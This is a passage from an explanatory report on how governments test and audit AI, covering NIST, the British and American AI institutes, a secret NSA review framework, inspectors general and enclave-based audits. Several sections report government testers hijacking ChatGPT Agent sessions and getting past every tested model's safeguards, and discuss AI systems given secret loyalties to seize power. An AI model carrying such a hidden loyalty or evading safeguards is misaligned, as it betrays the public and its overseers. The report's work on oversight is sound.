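When algorithms compared one photograph with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. At the high end, an algorithm that wrongly matched one pair of white faces in 100,000 might wrongly match one pair in 1,000 from another group. False negatives varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests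 that the training photographs mattered, though the study didn't test this directly.

An overall accuracy figure would have hidden these differences, just as an overall miss rate could hide the triage model's failures in one language. Finding the differences required millions of labelled photographs, which only a government was likely to have. The results were also awkward for the government, because its agencies used face recognition at borders and in criminal investigations.

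NIST tests the software that a developer submits, which may differ from the product a police force buys. Its 2019 study included no surveillance video, in which poor lighting and odd angles would probably have caused more errors. Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont objected in Slate in 2019 that NIST's face recognition programme used photographs of vulnerable people, including visa applicants and abused children, without their consent.

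A sealed test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each published score reveals a little about it. Suppose a sealed test has 500 questions and a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 70% right on average. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 74% by chance alone. NIST therefore limits how often a developer can submit an algorithm.

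In 2023 NIST split its face recognition testing programme in two. One part tests whether software can recognise people, and the other tests related tasks such as estimating age and detecting faked photographs. NIST was still accepting algorithms and updating its public results in 2025.

NIST extended the approach in July 2026 with the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades AI models in selected areas on data that NIST keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Frontier models will be harder to test this way than face recognition software because they need large numbers of specialised chips and their developers are reluctant to let the weights leave their own facilities. If NIST has to send its questions to a developer's servers instead, it should treat those questions as exposed after the first run.

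### The British and American institutes

Two small government bodies do most of the official testing of frontier models. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The United States followed with an institute inside NIST, and the Trump administration renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both bodies test models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before the models are public.

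OpenAI described some of CAISI's and UK AISI's findings in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with much deeper access than the public has, including unreleased prototypes and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around those safeguards.

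These accounts come from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose, but they describe real flaws that its own staff had missed. They also show that government testers can be useful without publishing anything, as long as the developer wants to fix what they find. This work is much less useful to a customer choosing between models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute wrote that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. It reported that this took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later, but it didn't name either model.

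CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. According to CNN, CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later at the request of the White House, which said it would conflict with a coming executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect.

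CAISI kept testing, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its results had little effect because nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on them. Officials disagreed about who should do the testing. Some wanted to send it through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secrets. Others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. CAISI had about 30 people at the time.

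By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director. The administration had hired one in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and still wasn't publishing its research. The administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House and also planned to move three senior ones there. The Information first reported the planned move, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated it in October.

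### Executive Order 14409

CAISI had to make way for the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

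The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers of these models.

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the model and setting the threshold | The NSA and other agencies | No |
| Labelling it a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | No |
| Giving the government early access | The developer | Yes, on paper |
| Choosing the "trusted partners" who get the model early | The developer and the government together | Yes, on paper |

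The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. That is reasonable compared with the week outside evaluators had for two of Anthropic's models in 2025, but the government could get less. The order requires protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. It also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

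Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers can't opt out of the label. The agencies need to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". But the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model. If a developer declined to take part, the NSA would probably have to wait until it could buy access like any other customer.

Some critics thought from the start that the scheme would work as a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that events had already confirmed this. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request.

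According to Constantin (2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

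In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy of the AI review framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition of groups from the left and right also called for its publication. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies had seen the framework, but the government had mostly left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small developer could therefore be subject to rules that its biggest competitors have read but it has not.

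The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models and the chance to check them independently of the US government.

On 29 September, the president and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a separate set of voluntary standards. The standards include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). ABC News noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would check that the companies comply.

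The most recent account suggests that the government does more than the order describes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime. The story names neither the models nor its sources, so it doesn't establish how often this happens or whether the companies had any real choice. But the account fits the restrictions that critics described in June. If the account is right, the voluntary scheme can stop a release without the public learning which model failed or why.

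### The dispute over secret benchmarks

Governments have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers train models on so much internet text that published questions are likely to end up in the training data, and a model can then score well from memory. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train its model to score just below it.

A test of hacking ability may be dangerous to publish. A realistic one could include working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed and reveal which targets the NSA considers weak. The government faced a similar problem when AI companies told it they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work and build on it.

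But tests often contain mistakes, and someone has to be able to find them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU, then one of the most widely used exams for language models. They estimated that 6.5% of the questions contained errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. They could do this because anyone can download MMLU. The NSA's experts may be more careful, but outsiders can't correct any errors they make.

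A developer also has no way to challenge the result. Breaking Defense reported that Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". A developer whose model is wrongly labelled could lose weeks of sales or be pressed to limit the model to a few customers. The public worries more about a model wrongly left below the threshold, and is even less likely to learn about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

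These objections are mostly about secrecy the test doesn't need. NIST has kept its photographs sealed for years while publishing its test plans, the meaning of each score and the results by name. The NSA could do something similar without teaching anyone to attack a computer. It could publish the kinds of skill it measures, a few retired questions and how often its test gives a different result when repeated, while keeping the live questions and the exact threshold classified. It could also let a developer send a cleared expert to examine a disputed result.

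Keeping the framework secret is even harder to justify, because it is a set of procedures rather than a test. The government could remove any passages that describe sensitive capabilities. It's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which companies are eligible, how long the government keeps a model or how a developer can appeal.

A reduced result is useful only if the reader knows what it means. If a government laboratory tested the triage model on sealed intercepts and told the legislative committee that the model had passed, but kept the pass mark secret, the committee couldn't tell whether the model missed 1% of priority documents or 10%.

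### Testers who answer to the president

A government laboratory has a strong incentive to look for models that could help terrorists or foreign spies, but much less incentive to look for one that favours the people who run the government. Such a model might play down evidence against the president, or help officials with requests it would refuse from anyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss an extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which a small group, possibly including a head of state, gives AI systems a secret loyalty and uses them to seize power.

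Government testers can check for political bias if they choose to. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI has published no comparable test of whether American models favour the American government. That may only reflect its priorities, but such a test would be risky for officials who report to the White House.

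The administration also has views on how models should answer political questions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and he named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. A president can reasonably want neutral software. But a developer seeking government contracts might decide that the safest way to comply is to make its model lean slightly towards the president, and the testers who should notice that lean work for him too.

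The new leadership makes the conflict of interest more obvious. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by four people who report to him and his chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). They include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. No evidence has emerged that any of the four has changed a test result, but a company in a dispute with the administration would have reason to worry about how the NSA will treat its next model.

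NIST's 2019 study shows that an executive-branch laboratory can publish findings unwelcome to its own government. The laboratory's staff were career scientists with a published method and a regular series of reports, so outsiders would have noticed a missing report. CAISI had some of that protection against suppression until it stopped publishing.

Private auditors, universities and foreign institutes can test publicly sold models for political favouritism, because this doesn't require nuclear secrets or classified exploits. Finding a well-hidden loyalty would probably require access to the weights, though. These outsiders can't test a model that an agency has adapted on a classified network. If a model that triages messages secretly gave priority to those mentioning the president's critics, its miss rate could still be below 1%, and a laboratory that tested only the miss rate would pass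 it. Someone inside the government would have to examine what the model flags and who asked for it. That person would need a legal right to the records and some protection from being fired for looking.

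## Inspectors general and other watchdogs with legal access

Congress has placed inspectors general inside nearly every large federal agency. They report to both the agency's head and Congress, and they have a legal right to examine secret records even if the office that owns the records objects. Few people outside the chain of command have such broad access to AI on classified networks. So far, inspectors have used it mainly to check whether agencies appointed AI officers, wrote policies and reported to Congress on time. They have published very little about whether any AI system gives correct answers.

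### Broad access but no power to order changes

Each inspector general runs an Office of Inspector General (OIG) with its own auditors and investigators. The Pentagon's office is called DoD OIG in older documents and DoW OIG in newer ones because the department was renamed. In June 2026, the office reminded officials of its powers in a memorandum, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives its staff access to whatever people and materials they "determine necessary". The act therefore lets the inspector decide who needs the data, a decision that the need-to-know rule leaves to the office that owns them.

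A separate law covers the inspector general of the intelligence community, who oversees programmes run by the director of national intelligence. The director coordinates 18 intelligence agencies and offices. According to IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026), this inspector has a right of "direct access" to all the information the job requires, regardless of classification or compartment. Inspectors can also subpoena documents from companies, so the triage model's supplier would find it hard to withhold its internal test results.

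An inspector general's legal access has exceptions. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining intelligence matters or operational plans, and the director of national intelligence can stop the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital security interests. In either case, Congress receives an explanation.

Delay is probably the more common obstacle. IC OIG reported "substantive delays" in getting information between October 2025 and March 2026. The office has no technical connection to most records outside the director's own headquarters, so it has to ask other agencies for them. Sometimes the people it asks work for the subjects of the inquiry or closely with them, and the office warns that this creates opportunities for concealment. An audit of the triage model would have the same weakness if the official who exported the logs had also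 raised the threshold.

After a review, an inspector general can recommend changes but can't order anyone to switch a system off. The agency may disagree with the recommendations, and even if it agrees, it can take years to act. Inspectors can also refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department and tell Congress that an agency is ignoring them.

### How a secret report reaches the public

The inspector sends a classified report to the agency and the congressional committees that oversee it. The public may get a redacted copy, a short summary or only the title. Anyone can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold properly classified passages.

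Most summaries appear in the report that each inspector writes twice a year and gives to the agency's head by 30 April or 31 October. As the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* explains, the head then has 30 days to send it to Congress and 60 more to release it. The public might therefore not learn of an audit finished in early October until late July, even if every deadline is met. In practice, between 2020 and 2024, these reports became public an average of 53 days after the reporting period ended. For the second half of fiscal year 2025 they took 106 days, apparently in part because of a 43-day government shutdown.

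*Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, a Biden-era essay in Just Security, proposed requiring agencies to review their AI inventories, impact assessments and studies of effectiveness for declassification, and to write an unclassified summary whenever redactions would make a document unintelligible. The government already does something similar with significant opinions of the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Officials remove some operational details, but the published opinions still describe how the surveillance works and where agencies broke the rules. The same procedure would suit inspectors' reports on AI, which are likely to contain fewer operational secrets than a surveillance order.

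### What the public knows about AI at the NSA

In August 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of how the NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence, the interception of communications (DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration of Artificial Intelligence*). The office ended the project in July 2021 and restarted it a month later as a joint evaluation with the NSA's inspector general, according to Inside Defense. Neither office publicly explained the cancellation. NSA OIG's *DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation* (2021) mentions both announcements but not the cancellation between them.

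The stated aim was to assess whether the NSA's work followed Pentagon and intelligence community guidance on AI. An agency could follow that guidance closely and still use a model that missed important messages, so checking compliance does not establish how well its models work.

The NSA's inspector general later completed a separate audit of AI. NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes the audit's aims in three paragraphs but its result in one sentence, which says that the NSA's system for governing AI was still evolving and that the agency "could strengthen governance and oversight of AI capabilities". This could refer to something as minor as an unsigned policy or as serious as an unchecked model that chose whose messages analysts read. The inspector gave readers nothing to compare the sentence with, whereas the British board overseeing Huawei's equipment had published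 earlier reports that helped readers interpret its phrase "limited assurance".

The same report suggests follow-through is a bigger problem than open resistance. The NSA accepted every recommendation in that six-month period, and the inspector recorded no interference. Yet 228 recommendations were still open at the end of March 2025. Three dated from March 2011, and 28 from before 2020. The public list gives only dates and reference numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether the oldest ones concern serious weaknesses or outdated paperwork.

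An outside accounting firm gave no opinion on the NSA's 2024 accounts because the agency couldn't produce enough evidence for some large balances. Auditors also gave no opinion on the 2025 accounts of the director of national intelligence's office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery.

Agencies have kept financial accounts for much longer than they have kept records of AI systems, so an agency that can't support its own balances may also struggle to show which version of a model it was running on a given day, and at what threshold. When financial auditors lack adequate evidence, they decline to give an opinion and say so publicly. An inspector who couldn't obtain a triage model's logs could do the same, and a legislative committee would learn more from that than from a sentence about opportunities to strengthen governance.

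### Four inspectors with the same assignment

The NSA audit was one of several that Congress ordered in the defence authorisation act for 2023. Section 6721, which AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (2022) reproduces, gave every inspector general responsible for an intelligence agency or office two years to examine:

1. its efforts to acquire and use AI, and whether these followed the intelligence community's AI policies and principles;
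2. how far it had carried out the act's requirements on emerging technology;
3. any administrative or technical barriers to adopting AI faster.

Congress didn't ask how often the systems were wrong. An inspector could have looked at error rates, because the policies in the first item cover accuracy, ethics and auditability. But in the third item, Congress assumed that faster adoption was desirable. The law required inspectors to brief congressional committees but not to publish anything.

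The inspectors general of the Justice, Energy and Treasury departments published detailed reports: *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (Justice, 2024), *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (Energy, 2024) and *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Treasury, 2025). Each inspector general counted the requirements that applied to the offices being audited, so the totals differ.

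| Inspector | Audited | Requirements counted | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA OIG | The NSA | Not disclosed | The NSA could improve its governance of AI | One sentence of findings |
| DOJ OIG | The FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | 15 | Ten depended on the director of national intelligence; of the other five, the FBI had completed three and the DEA office four | A detailed report |
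| DOE OIG | The Energy Department's intelligence office | 13 | The office had completed one; 11 depended on the director | A detailed report |
| Treasury OIG | The Treasury's intelligence office | 23 | The office had no AI; it had completed three of the seven requirements that were mainly its own | A detailed report |

All three published reports attribute much of the delay to the director of national intelligence, who had not issued guidance that the other agencies needed. No single inspector's report would have shown how widespread the problem was. Other failures in the reports were less forgivable. Every intelligence agency and office owed Congress a report on its AI efforts by 21 June 2023. The Treasury's acting chief information officer thought he was writing only part of his office's report until the day it was due, when he learned he was responsible for all of it. It arrived 33 days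 late. The FBI, the DEA and the Energy Department still hadn't submitted theirs more than a year after the deadline.

The Justice audit comes closest to examining AI in use. The FBI's AI Ethics Council votes on whether a proposed use meets ethical requirements, and in 2024 pending reviews had been waiting an average of 170 days, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns*. But the FBI can't always tell which of its software contains AI, because suppliers may build it into a product without disclosing it and rarely provide a list of components that would reveal it. Any audit that starts from the FBI's inventory of AI systems could therefore miss some.

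The DEA's intelligence office used a single AI tool, which another intelligence agency had built. It sorts and summarises foreign news reports about drugs, a simpler, unclassified version of the triage model's job. The auditors interviewed officials and read policies, forms and correspondence. These methods can establish whether an office has a policy, but not how many important reports the tool misses.

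They also noticed that the office's staff were producing about 800 intelligence reports a month without automation, and recommended that the DEA work out how AI could help. This was a reasonable answer to Congress's question, since slow manual work has its own drawbacks. But the recommendation could become awkward if the DEA bought a system partly because of it and the same inspector then had to judge whether the purchase was a mistake. Four of the audit's five recommendations were still open at the end of May 2025, according to DOJ OIG.

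The Energy Department's national laboratories build AI systems that other intelligence agencies pay for. The department's inspector general left those systems out of its audit. If the NSA paid for a system, the NSA's inspector general would presumably have to check it, and the public might again get only one sentence about it.

These audits were required only once. The same section also required the director of national intelligence to submit annual progress reports, which may be classified, and the last is due on 23 December 2026. Inspectors can't compel an agency to act, but Congress can, and the audits may have had a lasting effect that way. IC OIG says its discussions with Congress about AI in the director's office led to several new provisions in the intelligence authorisation act for 2026.

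### Maven and the Pentagon's AI office

The Pentagon's inspector general has been more willing than the NSA's to criticise AI management publicly. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024) found that the office, which leads the Defense Department's work on AI, was late in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. As a result, other parts of the department didn't know exactly what the office was responsible for, and its duties had become confused with those of the chief information officer.

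The office gave the inspector its plan shortly before the report came out, according to Federal News Network. The timing suggests that the office hurried because the report was about to be published, though the plan may have been nearly finished anyway. The inspector was also able to release a redacted version of the full report because it covered management rather than intelligence.

Maven is a more sensitive programme, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find and track people and objects in surveillance imagery using computer vision. The NGA took over the imagery side in December 2022. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NGA announced a joint evaluation in September 2024 (DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*) and completed it in February 2026.

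According to the Pentagon inspector general's website, the report is classified and "no redacted version is available" (DoD OIG). The inspector general's public entry for the report lists one open recommendation, but shows only "Report is Classified" in place of the text (DoW OIG).

Yet the other inspector, NGA OIG, published a summary of that recommendation in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). It said the NGA should write down a formal process for integrating Maven's AI and getting it to users, with milestones, a maintenance plan, and a way to collect and rank users' requests. It also reported that the NGA had made "significant progress" in integrating Maven and supplying it to military users, but had no formal process for setting priorities among its AI capabilities. Since one office could publish this, the other probably didn't need to withhold the whole recommendation.

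The summary doesn't cover how often Maven mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, or whether it performs worse in bad weather or unfamiliar terrain. The classified report may, but the evaluation's stated objective was to assess how effectively the NGA had integrated and fielded Maven, and a programme can reach many users on schedule while still making too many mistakes.

In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began following up on earlier recommendations about AI. DoW OIG lists five reports for this follow-up. Two are about quantum technology and two, including the Maven evaluation, are classified, which leaves the 2024 report on the AI office as the only public one about AI. The other classified report, from August 2023, is about how the Pentagon's intelligence agencies use "human language technology", or software that transcribes, translates or sorts speech and text. Judging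 by its title, it may be the closest real counterpart to an audit of the triage model. The follow-up may establish whether agencies carried out the report's recommendations, but the public doesn't know what they were.

### Chicago's count of gunshot alerts

Chicago's inspector general, who has no access to secret intelligence, has published a more revealing audit than any of these. The city's police used ShotSpotter, a commercial system that detects gunfire through networked microphones and alerts police to its location. The company treats its technology as a trade secret, but the inspector general didn't need to see inside it because the city had its own records of what officers found when they responded to alerts.

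Chicago OIG's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to the end of May 2021. Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. The Columbia Chronicle's *Chicago Inspector General report questions ShotSpotter's value; ACLU concerned* adds that 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, led directly to officers stopping someone.

The report gives the share of alerts that produced evidence of a gun crime as 9.1%, which counts every alert without a recorded outcome as a failure. The share among alerts with an outcome is higher:

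4,556 ÷ 41,830 ≈ 10.9%

Nobody knows what happened at the other 8,346. Even if officers found evidence at every one of them, the share of all alerts would rise only to:

(4,556 + 8,346) ÷ 50,176 ≈ 25.7%

*Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, from ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking, argued that the inspector general had audited how the police used ShotSpotter, not how well it worked, and had relied on incomplete data. Both points have some merit. Someone can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, without dropping a cartridge case, so an alert with no evidence isn't necessarily a false alarm. But a city buys such a system to help its police, so it has good reason to care if at least 74% of alerts produce no evidence of a gun crime. The missing records were also a finding. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reported the inspector general's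 conclusion that if the police had information showing that ShotSpotter was valuable, their record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of it.

The inspector also read officers' reports and found that some officers cited frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping people there, which testing the microphones could not have revealed.

Chicago OIG published the figures without recommendations, and the city was slow to act on them. The city had already extended its ShotSpotter contract, and it kept the system until September 2024, after electing a mayor who had promised to remove it. Still, residents could cite numbers when they argued about ShotSpotter, which nobody outside the government can do with Maven.

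Chicago's method would need a change to answer the legislative committee's question about the triage model. Chicago's records begin with a ShotSpotter alert, so they can't show how many shootings the system missed. Similarly, counting how many of the triage model's flagged messages proved useful would show how much of the analysts' time it wastes, but the company's claim is about documents the model failed to flag.

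An inspector could get closer by working backwards from some of the attacks, arms deals and arrests that the agency learned about from informants, allies or the news. Cleared linguists could search the stored intercepts for messages about these events, then check the logs to see whether the model flagged each message. This would require far less reading than a random sample of 300,000 messages. The result would be biased towards events large enough to attract attention, so it couldn't confirm a miss rate below 1%, but a handful of serious misses would cast doubt on the claim. Inspectors general already have the legal access to do this.

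### The 2025 dismissals

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. One was Robert Storch, whose office had criticised the Pentagon's AI office two months earlier. No evidence suggests that AI had anything to do with the dismissals. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Congress had strengthened this rule in the same 2023 defence act that ordered the AI audits.

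Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. On that reading, the law delays a dismissal by a month and requires the president to explain it to Congress. An inspector working on an unwelcome report could get a lot done in that time, but probably couldn't complete an audit of a complex AI system.

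The president also dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that January. The board, an independent agency with access to classified material, examines counterterrorism programmes and held a public forum on AI in national security in 2024. The dismissals left one member, but the board needs a quorum of three to open new reviews or issue reports as a board. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that removing two of the members was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold that summer while it considered the government's appeal.

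Most inspectors general kept their jobs, and the offices of those who were dismissed continued to work under acting heads or successors. The Maven evaluation and the June 2026 follow-up both came after the dismissals. But the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, says that staff numbers have fallen and inspectors are doing less oversight.

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC OIG) has an ambitious programme, including a study of whether other federal watchdogs can obtain and protect the classified information they need. None of its descriptions of current audits and inspections mentions AI, though one is listed only as a "sensitive inspection". In the same report, the office promises "unwavering independence" but also says its duties align with the president's priorities for government accountability. That remark may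 be only a courtesy, but an inspector general auditing an AI system that the White House wanted to expand would have to be willing to disappoint the president, who can dismiss them.

### Watchdogs outside the agency

Some overseers work for the legislature or have their own legal status, so the head of the agency they examine can't dismiss them. Their access and powers vary widely.

| Body | Access to secret records | Power beyond recommendations | Closest published work on AI or automated analysis |
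|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. congressional intelligence committees | Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" | Can subpoena, change the law and withhold money | AI provisions in intelligence laws |
| U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Broad, but it can't sue for foreign intelligence records | None | Reviews of FBI face recognition and of Pentagon AI programmes |
| British Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Agencies must supply what inspectors ask for | Judges in the office can refuse to approve a warrant | Advice and passages in annual reports |
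| Canadian National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Everything except cabinet secrets | None | Review of automated screening of air passengers |
| Dutch review committee (CTIVD) | Direct access to the intelligence services' computer systems | Can stop some cyber operations | Review of automated searches of open sources |

The congressional committees could do the most about a bad system, since they control the budget. They can also investigate deeply, as the Senate committee did in its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. The study took about five years, and staff worked through more than six million pages in a building the agency provided. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed the staff's computer network. The committee then published a summary of about 500 pages from a report of more than 6,000. But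 staffs as small as those Deeks describes can give few subjects five years of attention, and an AI system might go through dozens of versions in that time.

The GAO, which works for Congress, has asked the kind of question about accuracy that section 6721 left out. In 2016 it examined an FBI system that compares a suspect's photograph with a database and returns a list of possible matches. The FBI had found in tests that a list of 50 candidates included the right person 86% of the time, but it hadn't tested how often the system returned innocent people. A list of 50 will nearly always include at least 49 innocent people, and the detection rate doesn't measure this. For the same reason, the triage model's miss rate needs to be paired with a limit on how much the model can flag.

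The GAO has no comparable leverage at the intelligence agencies. The law bars it from suing for records that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and the agencies have long preferred to deal with the intelligence committees. The GAO would probably get to examine the triage model only if those committees asked for the audit and supported the GAO in any dispute over access.

In Britain, senior judges in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect, and the office's inspectors later check how the agencies use them. Unlike American inspectors general, these judges could refuse the next warrant if an agency couldn't explain how an AI system would handle the messages it collected.

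The judges still depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, admitted to the commissioner that it had been keeping intercepted data without the legally required safeguards. People inside MI5 had known about the problem for years, while judges kept approving warrants in the belief that the safeguards were in place. The commissioner ruled that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully and increased inspections. The commissioner's office has a panel of technical advisers that considers AI, but no detailed audit of an AI system by the office seems to be public.

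In a published review relevant to the triage model, Canada's NSIRA examined how the border agency uses advance information about air passengers to decide whom to look at more closely. Staff and computers compared travellers with sets of indicators thought to suggest a risk. NSIRA found that the agency didn't document these choices well enough for anyone to verify that they all complied with the law, and that some indicators created a risk of discrimination. NSIRA had full legal access to the agency's records, but some that it needed didn't exist. It has since begun a wider review of AI in Canada's security agencies.

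The Dutch committee has the best answer to the delays that the American intelligence inspector complains about. Its staff can log in to the intelligence services' systems instead of asking the people under review to find and export the files. In 2022 it published a review of tools that the services use to search enormous collections of personal data from open and commercial sources, some of it originally leaked. The review found that the law hadn't anticipated such tools and didn't provide adequate safeguards for them. Since July 2024 the committee has also been able to order the services to stop certain cyber operations under way, though the services can appeal to a court.

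An overseer with that kind of access to the triage model could read the threshold from the system's settings every week and draw a fresh sample of messages without telling the agency which ones. It would still need technical staff to test the model and linguists to judge the messages, but it wouldn't have to rely on the agency's account of what the model was doing.

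## Running an audit inside a secure enclave

Inspectors general, cleared auditors and METR's reviewers all have to see the secrets they check, but a test inside a secure enclave is supposed to make that unnecessary. The enclave is an isolated part of a processor, and the machine's owner should not be able to read what is inside it. One party sends in the model's weights, another sends in the test questions, and a program that both have approved runs the test and releases only the result.

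Neither side then has to rely on the other's promise to delete anything, but both still have to trust the program and the company that made the chip. They also have to consider who can open the machine's case, because researchers published a series of physical attacks in 2025.

### How the hardware identifies a program

An ordinary processor works on unencrypted data, so whoever administers the machine can copy the data from its memory. Enclaves such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to prevent this and to produce evidence about the software inside them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process, which has five steps:

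1. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software outside the enclave, including the operating system, can read only scrambled data. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its fingerprint, just as an auditor can for a file of weights. Engineers call this measurement.
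3. The enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
4. The processor signs an attestation containing the measurements, the public key and a random number chosen by whoever asked for it. The random number shows that nobody has substituted an old attestation. The signing key comes from secrets that the maker burned into the chip, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.
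5. Each party checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. Only if they all match does it send its files, encrypted so that this enclave alone can open them.

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, was the first GPU with a protected mode of this kind, which works with an enclave on the main processor.

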